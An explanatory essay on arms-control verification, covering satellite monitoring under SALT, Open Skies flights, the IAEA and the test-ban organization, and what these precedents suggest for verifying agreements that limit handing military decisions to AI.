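# What the IAEA, the Test-Ban Organization, Open Skies and Cold War Satellite Monitoring Teach about Using AI as a Neutral Party between Rivals

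## What a neutral technical body does, and why limits on handing decisions to AI might need one

Rival states that agree to limit their weapons need a way to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Over the past seventy years they have tried spy satellites, shared observation flights, a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests, and international inspectors. In some cases they have given part of the work to a neutral technical body, an organization that gathers and reports evidence about compliance for all the parties and belongs to none of them. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

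Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty. Suppose that two hostile governments would both rather have an officer than an AI system decide when to fire a missile or attack a power grid. Each would stick to that if it could be sure the other did. But neither can see inside the other's headquarters, and from outside, software that recommends a strike looks much like software that orders one. An agreement between rival governments or firms to limit which decisions they hand over to AI systems (a delegation agreement) would have to overcome this problem. The neutral party might itself be an AI system (an AI intermediary) that examines the parties' data or conduct and reports, or rules, on compliance for both sides.

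### Why each side delegates

Competition pushes firms and governments to delegate decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses its title to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a firm that keeps people in charge of its investments and supply chain will decide more slowly and less well than a competitor that lets AI decide, and may become unable to compete. Governments face the same pressure from other governments, above all in defence. Restraint by one country is a poor remedy, because the most powerful economies may then be the ones where people have the least say. Rules that keep humans in charge also give up some of AI's benefits, and the more they give up, the stronger the temptation to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude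 that such limits depend on international coordination, and that even then they will mostly be stopgaps.

All of this is a forecast based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. But the case for a delegation agreement needs only the first step of the argument. It is enough for each side to believe that the other gains by delegating.

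The value of better information depends on what each side wants most. Suppose a government scores the outcomes as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration: 4 if both sides keep humans in charge, 3 if it alone delegates to AI, 2 if both delegate, and 0 if only its rival delegates. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its promise to keep humans in charge, the government's expected score is 4*p* if it does the same and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 if it delegates. Keeping humans in charge therefore has the higher expected score when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good evidence can be most of what the two sides need to cooperate in it. If both score the outcomes this way, a monitor that raises each side's confidence in the other from a half to nine tenths gives both a reason to keep humans in charge when they would otherwise have delegated.

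If the score for delegating alone rises from 3 to 5, delegating is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. A government with those preferences will keep its promise only if getting caught would hurt it, however good the monitor is. The first set of scores probably fits nuclear launch, since the United States and China have both said publicly that humans should control it. The second set is more plausible for cyberattacks or battlefield targeting, where speed is a bigger advantage.

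### What Washington and Beijing have said so far

No agreement limiting the delegation of decisions to AI is in force, though statements of principle have become more frequent. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither comes with verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to be a little more transparent to each other.

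The closest thing to an agreement limiting which decisions are handed to AI came in November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In one interview he described the scope as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", then as the launching of a major operation. An AI system that chose the target of a small raid by itself would violate the first version but might not violate the other two. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued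 a joint declaration at Shenzhen. It promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Nuclear arms control has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues.

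### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

"Checking" an agreement can mean monitoring, verification or enforcement. Monitoring is collecting evidence about what a party is doing, whether with a camera in a storage hall, a seismometer or an inspector's notebook. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do if it is not, from protesting to imposing sanctions or using force. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats monitoring as part of verification, but the distinction matters because different people can do the two jobs. For example, the operators of a sensor network can send out its readings and let each government draw its own conclusion.

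According to the handbook, verification detects breaches, deters them, and lets an honest party show that it is honest. Certainty is impossible, but verification needs only a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation in time to respond. There may be months to respond to a hidden missile factory, but there may be much less time with AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese specialists that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No inspectorate works that fast, but one could build up a record, in calmer times, of how each side's systems normally behave.

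Monitoring, verification and enforcement also depend on one another. *Chapter 7 Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) quotes Patricia Lewis, research director of the London institute Chatham House, on nuclear disarmament. She argues that without verification, a few national intelligence agencies are left to judge compliance, and that without impartial evidence there is no chance of enforcement. This is the main argument for a neutral body, because a government that accuses its rival based on its own secret intelligence is asking everyone else to take its word.

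UNIDIR observes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 INF Treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles altogether. By the same logic, a rule banning AI systems from any part in a nuclear launch would be easier to check than a rule that lets AI advise but requires a human to decide.

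Under the looser rule, a human can be present but decide very little. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where the Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that traced the strike to an AI targeting platform using outdated data that still listed the building as military. People were part of the process but, by this account, deferred to the AI, so an inspector who asked only whether a human was involved would have found nothing wrong.

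### Who does the inspecting

Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to consult. States made 17 new agreements with "verified compliance" in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The team defines verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but several of its examples, including the INF Treaty, relied on the two rivals inspecting each other. These counts are therefore better read as covering agreements with real inspection, whether or not the inspectors were neutral.

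Their material comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the centre first released in June 2024 and which includes a separate dataset on verification. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days working on it in small teams, looking for lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, sort the inspectors into three models:

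- **Party-on-party:** the states inspect each other. For thirteen years under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
- **Treaty-created body:** the agreement sets up its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.
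- **Borrowed body:** the parties use the inspectors of an organization that already exists.

The number of parties largely predicts which verification model is used. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives raw counts in which 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms (95%) are party-on-party. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% are party-on-party, 26% use a treaty-created body and 21% use a borrowed one. The last two add up to the 47% that Andersson Sundén and colleagues report for institutional inspectors.

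Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that these numbers cover 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues report 31. The figure of 31 is probably right, because a third team using the same database also has it. The percentages do not depend on the number of treaties, because both teams count the same 99 mechanisms. But a mechanism is a single provision for checking, and one treaty can contain many, so the 95% does not mean that 95% of bilateral treaties work this way.

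The record therefore offers little precedent for a neutral inspector between two rivals, and even in agreements among many parties, such inspectors account for slightly less than half of the mechanisms. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. In the top three, START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7), Washington and Moscow inspected each other. The scoring favours such treaties because it gives most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to the independence of the inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on the IAEA for inspections, ranked fourth at 48.8, so an outside body can evidently be intrusive when the parties want it to be.

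The case for a neutral body is strongest when many states or firms take part. Two parties can manage inspections of each other, but nobody could coordinate hundreds of such pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Parties also turn to institutions for challenge inspections, the most hostile kind, which one state demands because it suspects another. Chennery and colleagues found institutional inspectors in 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, but in only 21% of all mechanisms. States have tended not to use their right to demand these inspections when a great power backed the suspected state.

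When there are only two rivals, the case for a neutral body depends on what inspectors would need to see. At Votkinsk, the Americans could check compliance at the gate by looking at what was on the truck. Inspectors could not check so directly whether a person or an AI made a decision. They would need to examine software, logs and command procedures, which no general staff is likely to show its enemy's officers. It might conceivably show them to a third party that reported only the answer and kept the rest confidential, but nobody has yet tried this with military AI.

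### Four precedents, only two of them neutral bodies

The four arrangements that people often cite together as models of neutral monitoring differ a good deal in how much they involve a neutral party.

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used to watch another state from outside that state's territory. The two superpowers watched each other this way without a neutral party, and promised in their treaties not to interfere with each other's NTM. All ten non-interference clauses in the Uppsala data are in bilateral agreements.

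The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory and share the pictures. A commission of members' representatives dealt with questions about the rules, but the treaty set up no inspectorate to fly the planes or judge the photographs.

The test-ban organization, or CTBTO, is a full-fledged body with its own international staff. It runs the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 337 facilities for detecting vibrations and radioactive material from nuclear explosions. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

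The IAEA, founded in 1957, is also a neutral technical body, and it has the most experience of working inside the facilities it monitors. Its safeguards combine accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, and involve about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

Anyone borrowing from these arrangements for AI faces the same four issues. The first is independence. UNIDIR calls verification organizations "crucially dependent" on the political, financial and technical support of the states they watch, so it matters who pays, who supplies the staff and where the information comes from. The second is access, meaning what a party must open to view and what it may keep covered. Each side wants to see everything the other has, but can usually see only as much as it will show in return. The third is how to handle disputes, including who has the authority to say that a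 party broke the rules and what happens when that party denies it. The fourth is politicization. An accuser can present an ambiguous finding as proof, and UNIDIR also warns that a cheating state can pass its inspections and cite the result as evidence of compliance.

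## National technical means: rivals watching each other with their own satellites

During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other's missile bases by photographing them from orbit. In May 1972 they signed two agreements that relied on the same satellites for verification and let no inspectors into either country. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against those missiles.

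*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the two governments first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could hope to detect from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests. The negotiators of 1972 took the same approach. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

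### Three promises

In Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each side agreed to check compliance with its own national technical means, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A satellite meets that condition because no state owns the space above it, but a spy plane that crosses a border uninvited does not. Each side also promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other, which ruled out blinding or jamming a satellite. Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Article XII of the ABM Treaty imposed the same duties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*.

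The text never mentions satellites and does not list the sensors it protects, so neither government had to admit what it owned.

The concealment clause made some violations much easier to prove, because an accuser no longer had to show what was under a cover. A new cover over a missile silo could be a violation even if the silo was empty. But the clause did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. This evidently worried the Americans, who put on record six days before the signing how much the clause mattered to them for submarines in port or during fitting-out.

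### From a photograph to a count

A satellite photographs a missile field. Analysts look for the marks of a silo, such as a heavy lid, a fence and an access road, and compare the picture with earlier ones. They add new silos to a running list, remove any that the other side has visibly destroyed, and compare the total with the treaty limit. Clouds may block the view on one pass, but a silo takes months to build and does not move, so there will be other chances to photograph it.

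The comparison can require more than one count. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but every launcher above 740 had to replace an older one. An American analyst who counted 800 submarine launchers would also have to find 60 old ones that the Soviets had scrapped or were scrapping. The two sides agreed that the scrapping would begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials, which a satellite has a fair chance of photographing.

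Vague treaty wording could make even good satellite photographs inconclusive. The 1972 negotiators agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos "significantly", meaning by more than 10–15% of their present dimensions. A silo 15% wider has about 32% more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32). If it is also 15% deeper, it has about 52% more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), enough to hold a considerably bigger missile. The SALT II treaty (1979; also in a Federation of American Scientists copy) removed the ambiguity by capping the increase in volume at 32%, regardless of how it was split between width and depth.

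### Counting what is inside without looking

Both SALT agreements limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them. They set no overall limit on missiles or warheads in storage. SALT II did forbid systems for reloading silos quickly, and it barred both sides from keeping more spare missiles at the silos than they normally needed.

By 1979 counting launchers was no longer enough, because both countries had missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. A silo lid looks the same whether the missile beneath it carries one warhead or ten. SALT II therefore counted every launcher of a given type as a multiple-warhead launcher if a side had ever tested that type with multiple-warhead missiles, except for launchers at test ranges. The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, based on the most it had carried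 in flight tests.

Suppose American analysts had counted the following Soviet silos. The silo numbers are invented, but the maximums are the treaty's.

| Missile type | Silos counted | Maximum warheads per missile | Most warheads possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-16 | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| RS-18 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| RS-20 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Total | 650 | | 4,400 |

The total of 650 is within SALT II's limit of 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. If 50 of the RS-18s carried a single warhead, the true number of warheads would be 4,150, but all 650 silos would still count toward the limit. As long as neither side exceeds the maximums, the rule can overstate a force but never understate it. SALT II had no limit on total warheads, so Washington could have used the 4,400 only as an upper bound on the warheads it faced from these missiles. START I, signed in 1991, limited each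 side to 6,000 warheads.

The treaty's warhead maximums also had to be protected against evasion. A country could practise releasing an eleventh warhead from a missile without loading one, so the treaty counted each release manoeuvre in a test whether or not a warhead came off. The American Minuteman III was harder to verify. The United States had tested it with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and promised to keep to three. The Soviet Union could not have confirmed from orbit that any 100 silos held 300 warheads rather than 700.

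Sometimes the negotiators agreed to change equipment so that satellites could identify it. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev heavy bombers, which it used as tankers, so that their appearance would show they could not work as bombers. In two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty instead counted every silo as a multiple-warhead launcher, apparently because the different kinds of silo looked too much alike.

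A delegation agreement could borrow the type rule. If a government had ever tested a drone that chose its own targets, the parties could count every drone of that type as autonomous, whatever its current settings. Such tests would be harder to see than the superpowers' missile tests, which took place in the open sky, because engineers can test targeting software inside a building. An update can also change whether a person or the drone chooses the targets without altering the drone's appearance.

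### Where satellites were not enough

During a flight test, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its engineers. Each side listened to the other's signals, called telemetry, which became more valuable under SALT II because the treaty allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it could carry) differed by more than 5% from an existing type's. Telemetry was important for checking this limit because photographs could not show throw-weight, but Soviet engineers had begun to encrypt the signals.

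SALT II let both sides encrypt the signals from their missile tests, except when doing so "impedes verification". This was a weak compromise because it did not specify which measurements verification required. To complain about a missing signal, the United States would have had to explain why it needed that signal, revealing which transmissions it could intercept and understand. START I later banned most encryption of these signals and required the two sides to exchange recordings of them.

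Mobile missiles caused a different problem. A missile on a truck can move between two satellite passes, so analysts may miss it or count it twice. In 1972 the United States gave up its attempt to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. It declared instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union. In SALT II the Soviet Union agreed to give up one mobile missile, the RS-14, and not to produce its third stage. But production took place indoors, so satellites could not check that it had stopped.

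The INF Treaty of 1987 used on-site inspectors to check what satellites could not. The factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, went on making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. A photograph of a closed container leaving the factory could not show which missile was inside, so American inspectors lived at the gate. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. Both governments kept using satellites, and they also sent inspectors to missile bases and to the sites where crews destroyed the missiles.

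New START, which took effect in 2011, had no resident inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes a cheaper arrangement, in which Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk and reported its arrival at its destination. The United States then knew where and when to look with its satellites. Each missile also had its own identification number, which inspectors could check on one of their 18 visits a year.

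### Why nobody needed a referee, and what that cost

National technical means worked without a trusted third party because neither side had to believe what the other told it. Each side built its own satellites and interpreted its own pictures, and needed its rival only to not interfere. SALT II added an agreed database of each side's weapons, which the two governments were to update in the Standing Consultative Commission, their private forum for compliance questions. Either government could then object that a declared number looked wrong without explaining how it knew.

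Satellite monitoring was of little use to countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. Most of the countries that joined the 1963 test ban had no satellites, and could judge Soviet or American compliance only by what either government chose to tell them.

Even the superpowers could not make full use of their evidence, because publishing it could help the accused government hide its activities. A published photograph shows how sharp the camera is, and a published intercept shows which radio link is insecure. An accuser therefore had to choose between convincing other countries and preserving its ability to watch its rival.

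That choice would probably be harder with AI. The best evidence that a rival had handed a decision to an AI system might come from breaking into its military network, and the rival could cut off that source once it learned of the break-in. The parties also couldn't easily copy the bargain of 1972. Governments could promise to leave satellites alone because satellites stay outside their territory, but a government is unlikely to promise to leave foreign hackers alone inside its command system. If verifying limits on delegation to AI requires evidence from inside these systems, the parties will have to agree on how to let someone or something in.

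### After New START

When New START expired in February 2026, the promise of non-interference went with it. In the Aerospace Corporation's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START?* (2019), the analyst Michael Gleason had foreseen that the treaty's end would leave no such prohibition for the first time in 50 years. The clause does appear in the 1996 test-ban treaty, as the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed out, but that treaty is not in force. (Its clause also shows that the Uppsala database, which lists such clauses only in bilateral agreements, is incomplete on this point.)

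Published accounts give no sign that either country has since attacked the other's satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* points out that the promise also reassured each government about the sensors that warn it of a nuclear attack. One danger now is that if a warning satellite goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. CSIS's *A New Era* raises a more direct worry, citing a US intelligence report that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites.

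Verification under New START was failing before the treaty expired. In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), Edward Ifft writes that the United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and stopped sending the required data in 2023. Until then, the two sides had exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year. Ifft judges that satellites still monitor silos, submarines and heavy bombers well, but that each side is losing its ability to monitor the other's deployed warheads.

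This is the same weakness as in 1972, and it matters more now that both sides can put extra warheads on missiles they already have. The Council on Foreign Relations cites some estimates that the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads within a decade. Many could go into silos and submarines that Russia has already counted, and Russia could do the same with its own reserves. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council that without inspections, the range of intelligence estimates will widen and commanders will ask for more weapons to be safe.

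Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Washington did not reply before the deadline. The same organization's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would restore the limits, the data exchanges and the promise not to interfere. Each side would expose its weapons to the other's satellites instead of hosting on-site inspections. Modern satellites make this more practical than it was in the 1970s, but they still cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone unless someone removes the cover.

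Neither government has taken up the idea. The Shenzhen declaration set out no steps toward limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for claiming that arms control talks would resume, as RIA Novosti reported in *Ryabkov assesses the possibility of resuming dialogue on nuclear weapons* (2026).

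## Open Skies: agreed aircraft, agreed cameras and shared pictures

In July 1955, two years before the first satellite reached orbit, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, claiming that the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Spy satellites soon gave both countries much of what Eisenhower had wanted, without either needing the other's permission.

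President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 as a test of whether the Soviet Union was really opening up. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began negotiating the following February. By the time the negotiators finished, in March 1992, neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed. The Open Skies Treaty took almost ten more years to enter into force because every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year, including Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, needed to ratify it first. The signatories made some 400 trial flights before the treaty took effect in January 2002, according to Spitzer's *Open Skies in Turbulence* (2023).

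According to the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the treaty's commission in Vienna, the treaty is meant to promote openness about military activities and help monitor other agreements, such as the one that limited conventional forces in Europe. The treaty itself does not limit any weapons.

### One flight, from quota to copies

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) regulates flights, such as an American flight over Russia, almost hour by hour.

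Under Open Skies, each member had a yearly quota of flights it had to accept, based loosely on the size of its territory: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. A member could make no more flights than it had to accept, and no single state could use more than half of another's quota. In the first year's distribution, the United States had the right to make eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and they had the right to make four over the United States.

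The United States had to notify Russia and every other member at least 72 hours before its plane arrived in Russia. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and could insist on supplying the plane itself. Using a Russian plane removed any worry about hidden equipment, but the Americans had to use Russian cameras.

If the Americans brought their own plane, its camera openings were covered so that they could not take pictures on the way in. The covers could be removed only from outside. Up to ten Russian inspectors then had eight hours to examine the plane with X-rays, ultrasound and a video probe. They checked that the cameras matched the ones members had certified and that the plane carried nothing forbidden, such as equipment for recording radio signals. If they found something the Americans could not explain, Russia could prohibit the flight.

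The Americans handed over their route only after reaching the airfield. It could pass over any point in Russia, but it could not exceed a maximum length (6,500 km for flights from Magadan in the far east), circle a point or cross its own path. Russia had four hours to accept the route or propose changes, and no change could put any part of the country off limits. If the two sides had not agreed within eight hours, the Americans could go home without using any of their quota.

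The Americans submitted the plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. A Russian base commander therefore had at least four days' warning that a plane was coming, but perhaps only one day's warning that it would fly over the base. A day is enough time to cover a few vehicles but hardly enough to move a division.

Two Russian monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor for each station that controlled sensors flew with the Americans. They could enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the cameras operate. The crew could not transmit any pictures during the flight.

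Afterwards the two sides sealed the film together, and officials from both could watch the laboratory develop it. If there was one negative, the Americans kept it and the Russians received a copy. If two cameras had each produced a negative, the side that had not supplied the plane chose first, so the other side had nothing to gain by spoiling one. Within a week of leaving, the Americans sent all members a report, signed by both sides, showing where and when each sensor had been on. Any member could then buy copies of the pictures.

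### Why the cameras were deliberately ordinary

The treaty limited how much detail the sensors could show. Their ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate, could be no finer than 30 cm for film and video cameras, 50 cm for infrared sensors and 3 metres for radar. All the sensors had to be equipment that any member could buy. A 30 cm picture is good enough to tell a tank from a truck, but American spy satellites could take more detailed pictures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), most analysts agreed when the United States signed that it would learn little from the flights that its satellites had not already shown.

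The limits on the cameras made it easier for governments to let the planes in. A US Senate committee concluded in 1993 that the flights would reveal little or no sensitive defence information, because the cameras were limited and the host country had time to prepare.

Most European members had no reconnaissance satellites, as two Hamburg researchers noted in a report cited by The Moscow Times (2020). The flights gave them evidence that did not depend on what Washington chose to share. Ukraine used the flights to assess the Russian troop build-up near its eastern border, according to CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty*. Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus (Graef 2020, *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*).

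The pictures also eased the accuser's dilemma that came with satellites, because a government could show an Open Skies photograph to any other member without revealing how good its secret cameras were. The accused state could not easily call the photograph a forgery, since it already had the same picture and had watched the other side take it. But member governments shared the data only with each other, so the pictures could do little to persuade the public. Graef notes that they did not share it even with NATO or the OSCE as organizations.

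Small states were not fully independent either. By 2020 only nine members had certified planes, and one of those, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Members without planes leased them or shared flights. European states and Canada had made 57 flights aboard the American plane, which could fly more than 6,000 km without refuelling. The Swedish and Romanian planes could fly less than 3,000 km, too little for much of Siberia.

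### Testing a camera together

Before a new type of plane could make observation flights, other members had the right to help test its sensors. The annexes in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* normally allowed up to 40 experts, with no more than four from any one country. The experts could spend three eight-hour periods examining the plane on the ground. A crew then flew it over a target of black and white bars of different widths, and the experts worked out the camera's resolution from the pictures.

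The size of the smallest detail a camera can resolve increases roughly in proportion to its height. If it resolves 20 cm from 2,000 metres, it will resolve 30 cm from 2,000 × 30/20 = 3,000 metres. The experts would therefore set 3,000 metres as the minimum height for using that camera, so that its pictures showed nothing finer than 30 cm. During a flight, the host's monitors could check the height on the altimeter without having to judge the quality of a foreign lens.

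Members could not use the plane until the experts agreed on their report. Countries that had not taken part in the certification could not reject the result. Devices that handle secret measurements also need joint certification, under harder conditions.

The change from film to digital cameras tested this system. In February 2016 Russia asked to fly over the United States with digital cameras, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline, *Treaty on Open Skies*. Three committee chairmen in the House of Representatives urged President Obama to refuse. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, warned that digital techniques would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. The administration approved the request that June. In September 2018 the United States at first would not accept a newer Russian plane, the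 Tu-214ON, but did so later that month.

*The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef, 2020) describes the alarm as surprising, because the resolution limit had not changed since 2002 and every member had welcomed the switch to digital. That is a good answer to the claim that the new cameras captured more detail, but it does not fully answer Stewart, because a limit on resolution does not limit what a computer can extract from thousands of pictures. Parties to a delegation agreement would have the same problem with any logs they shared, since a later AI model might find secrets in records that looked harmless when the parties agreed to share them.

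### Restrictions and counter-restrictions

The most damaging disputes were about where the planes could fly. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of a non-member's border, and from 2010 Russia applied that rule to its borders with the two regions. No other member accepted this, because they all regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a member. In 2012 Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights.

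The closed strip hid little, because American panoramic cameras could see more than 10 km sideways in good weather, as Graef points out. The dispute over the regions' status did far more harm. When Russia won a flight over Georgia in the negotiations for 2018, Georgia withheld its consent from the entire package of quotas, and no member could make regular flights that year. The treaty's fallback for such deadlocks carries over the previous year's distribution for the state in dispute, but it did not keep regular flights going in 2018. They resumed in 2019 after Russia dropped its request.

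Russia's other main restriction was on flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish flight zigzagged over the region and, by Russia's account, disrupted civilian air traffic. Two months later Russia limited flights there to 500 km. Russia argued that a single flight of that length could still cover between 77% and 98% of the region, so CSIS overstates the limit when it describes it as keeping flights out of Kaliningrad.

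Access was also most limited in the places where observation mattered most. A year after a civilian airliner was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the United States still had not been able to fly near either side of the Russian–Ukrainian border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties Closing Skies*. In September 2019 Russia agreed to an American and Canadian team's route, then refused to let the team fly over part of a major military exercise, citing flight safety.

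The United States began to retaliate in 2017. It limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and closed two air bases to Russian crews. Russia then closed three of its bases to American flights. In 2018 Congress suspended funding for the treaty until Russia fully complied.

### A commission that could not rule

Members could take complaints to the Open Skies Consultative Commission. It decided by consensus, so any member, including the accused state, could block a finding. Its proceedings were confidential unless members agreed otherwise, and the treaty provided no court or arbitrator to appeal to.

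The commission could settle a dispute when both sides wanted to. In 2016 Russia lifted its altitude restrictions over Chechnya, and the United States gave access to all its island territories, as Russia had long requested. The commission had less success with disputes over sovereignty. Turkey does not recognize the Republic of Cyprus and has blocked it from joining the treaty since 2002. Greece's efforts to put the issue on the agenda interrupted the commission's normal work from January 2011 to July 2013.

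The Kaliningrad dispute should have been easier to settle, because the treaty has a test for it. A state may set a separate flight limit for a detached territory if it lies more than 600 km from the mainland, or if its distance from the airfield is more than 35% of the maximum flight distance. The maximum from Kubinka, the airfield near Moscow, was 5,500 km, which puts the 35% threshold at 1,925 km. Kaliningrad is only about 1,000 km from Kubinka and less than 600 km from the rest of Russia. Graef concludes that neither condition applied. An arbitrator could have settled the point quickly, but no one had the authority to do so.

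That left retaliation, which works poorly in a monitoring agreement because each round reduces what both sides can see. Limiting Russian flights over Hawaii, for example, did not let NATO see any more of Kaliningrad.

An AI intermediary that only interpreted the rules would not have solved this, since plenty of people could already interpret them. A delegation agreement could fail in the same way if a government cited cybersecurity to keep a monitor away from a particular server, much as Russia cited flight safety. Sometimes the concern would be genuine, so the parties would need to agree in advance on who decides whether a concern is genuine and how much access continues until they decide.

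### Why Washington left and its allies stayed

In October 2019, President Trump signed an internal memorandum on leaving the treaty, according to *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (Graef, 2020). The United States gave formal notice in May 2020 and left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that Russia had violated the treaty for years and that the United States could not stay in agreements that the other side broke. He also accused Russia of using the pictures to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe.

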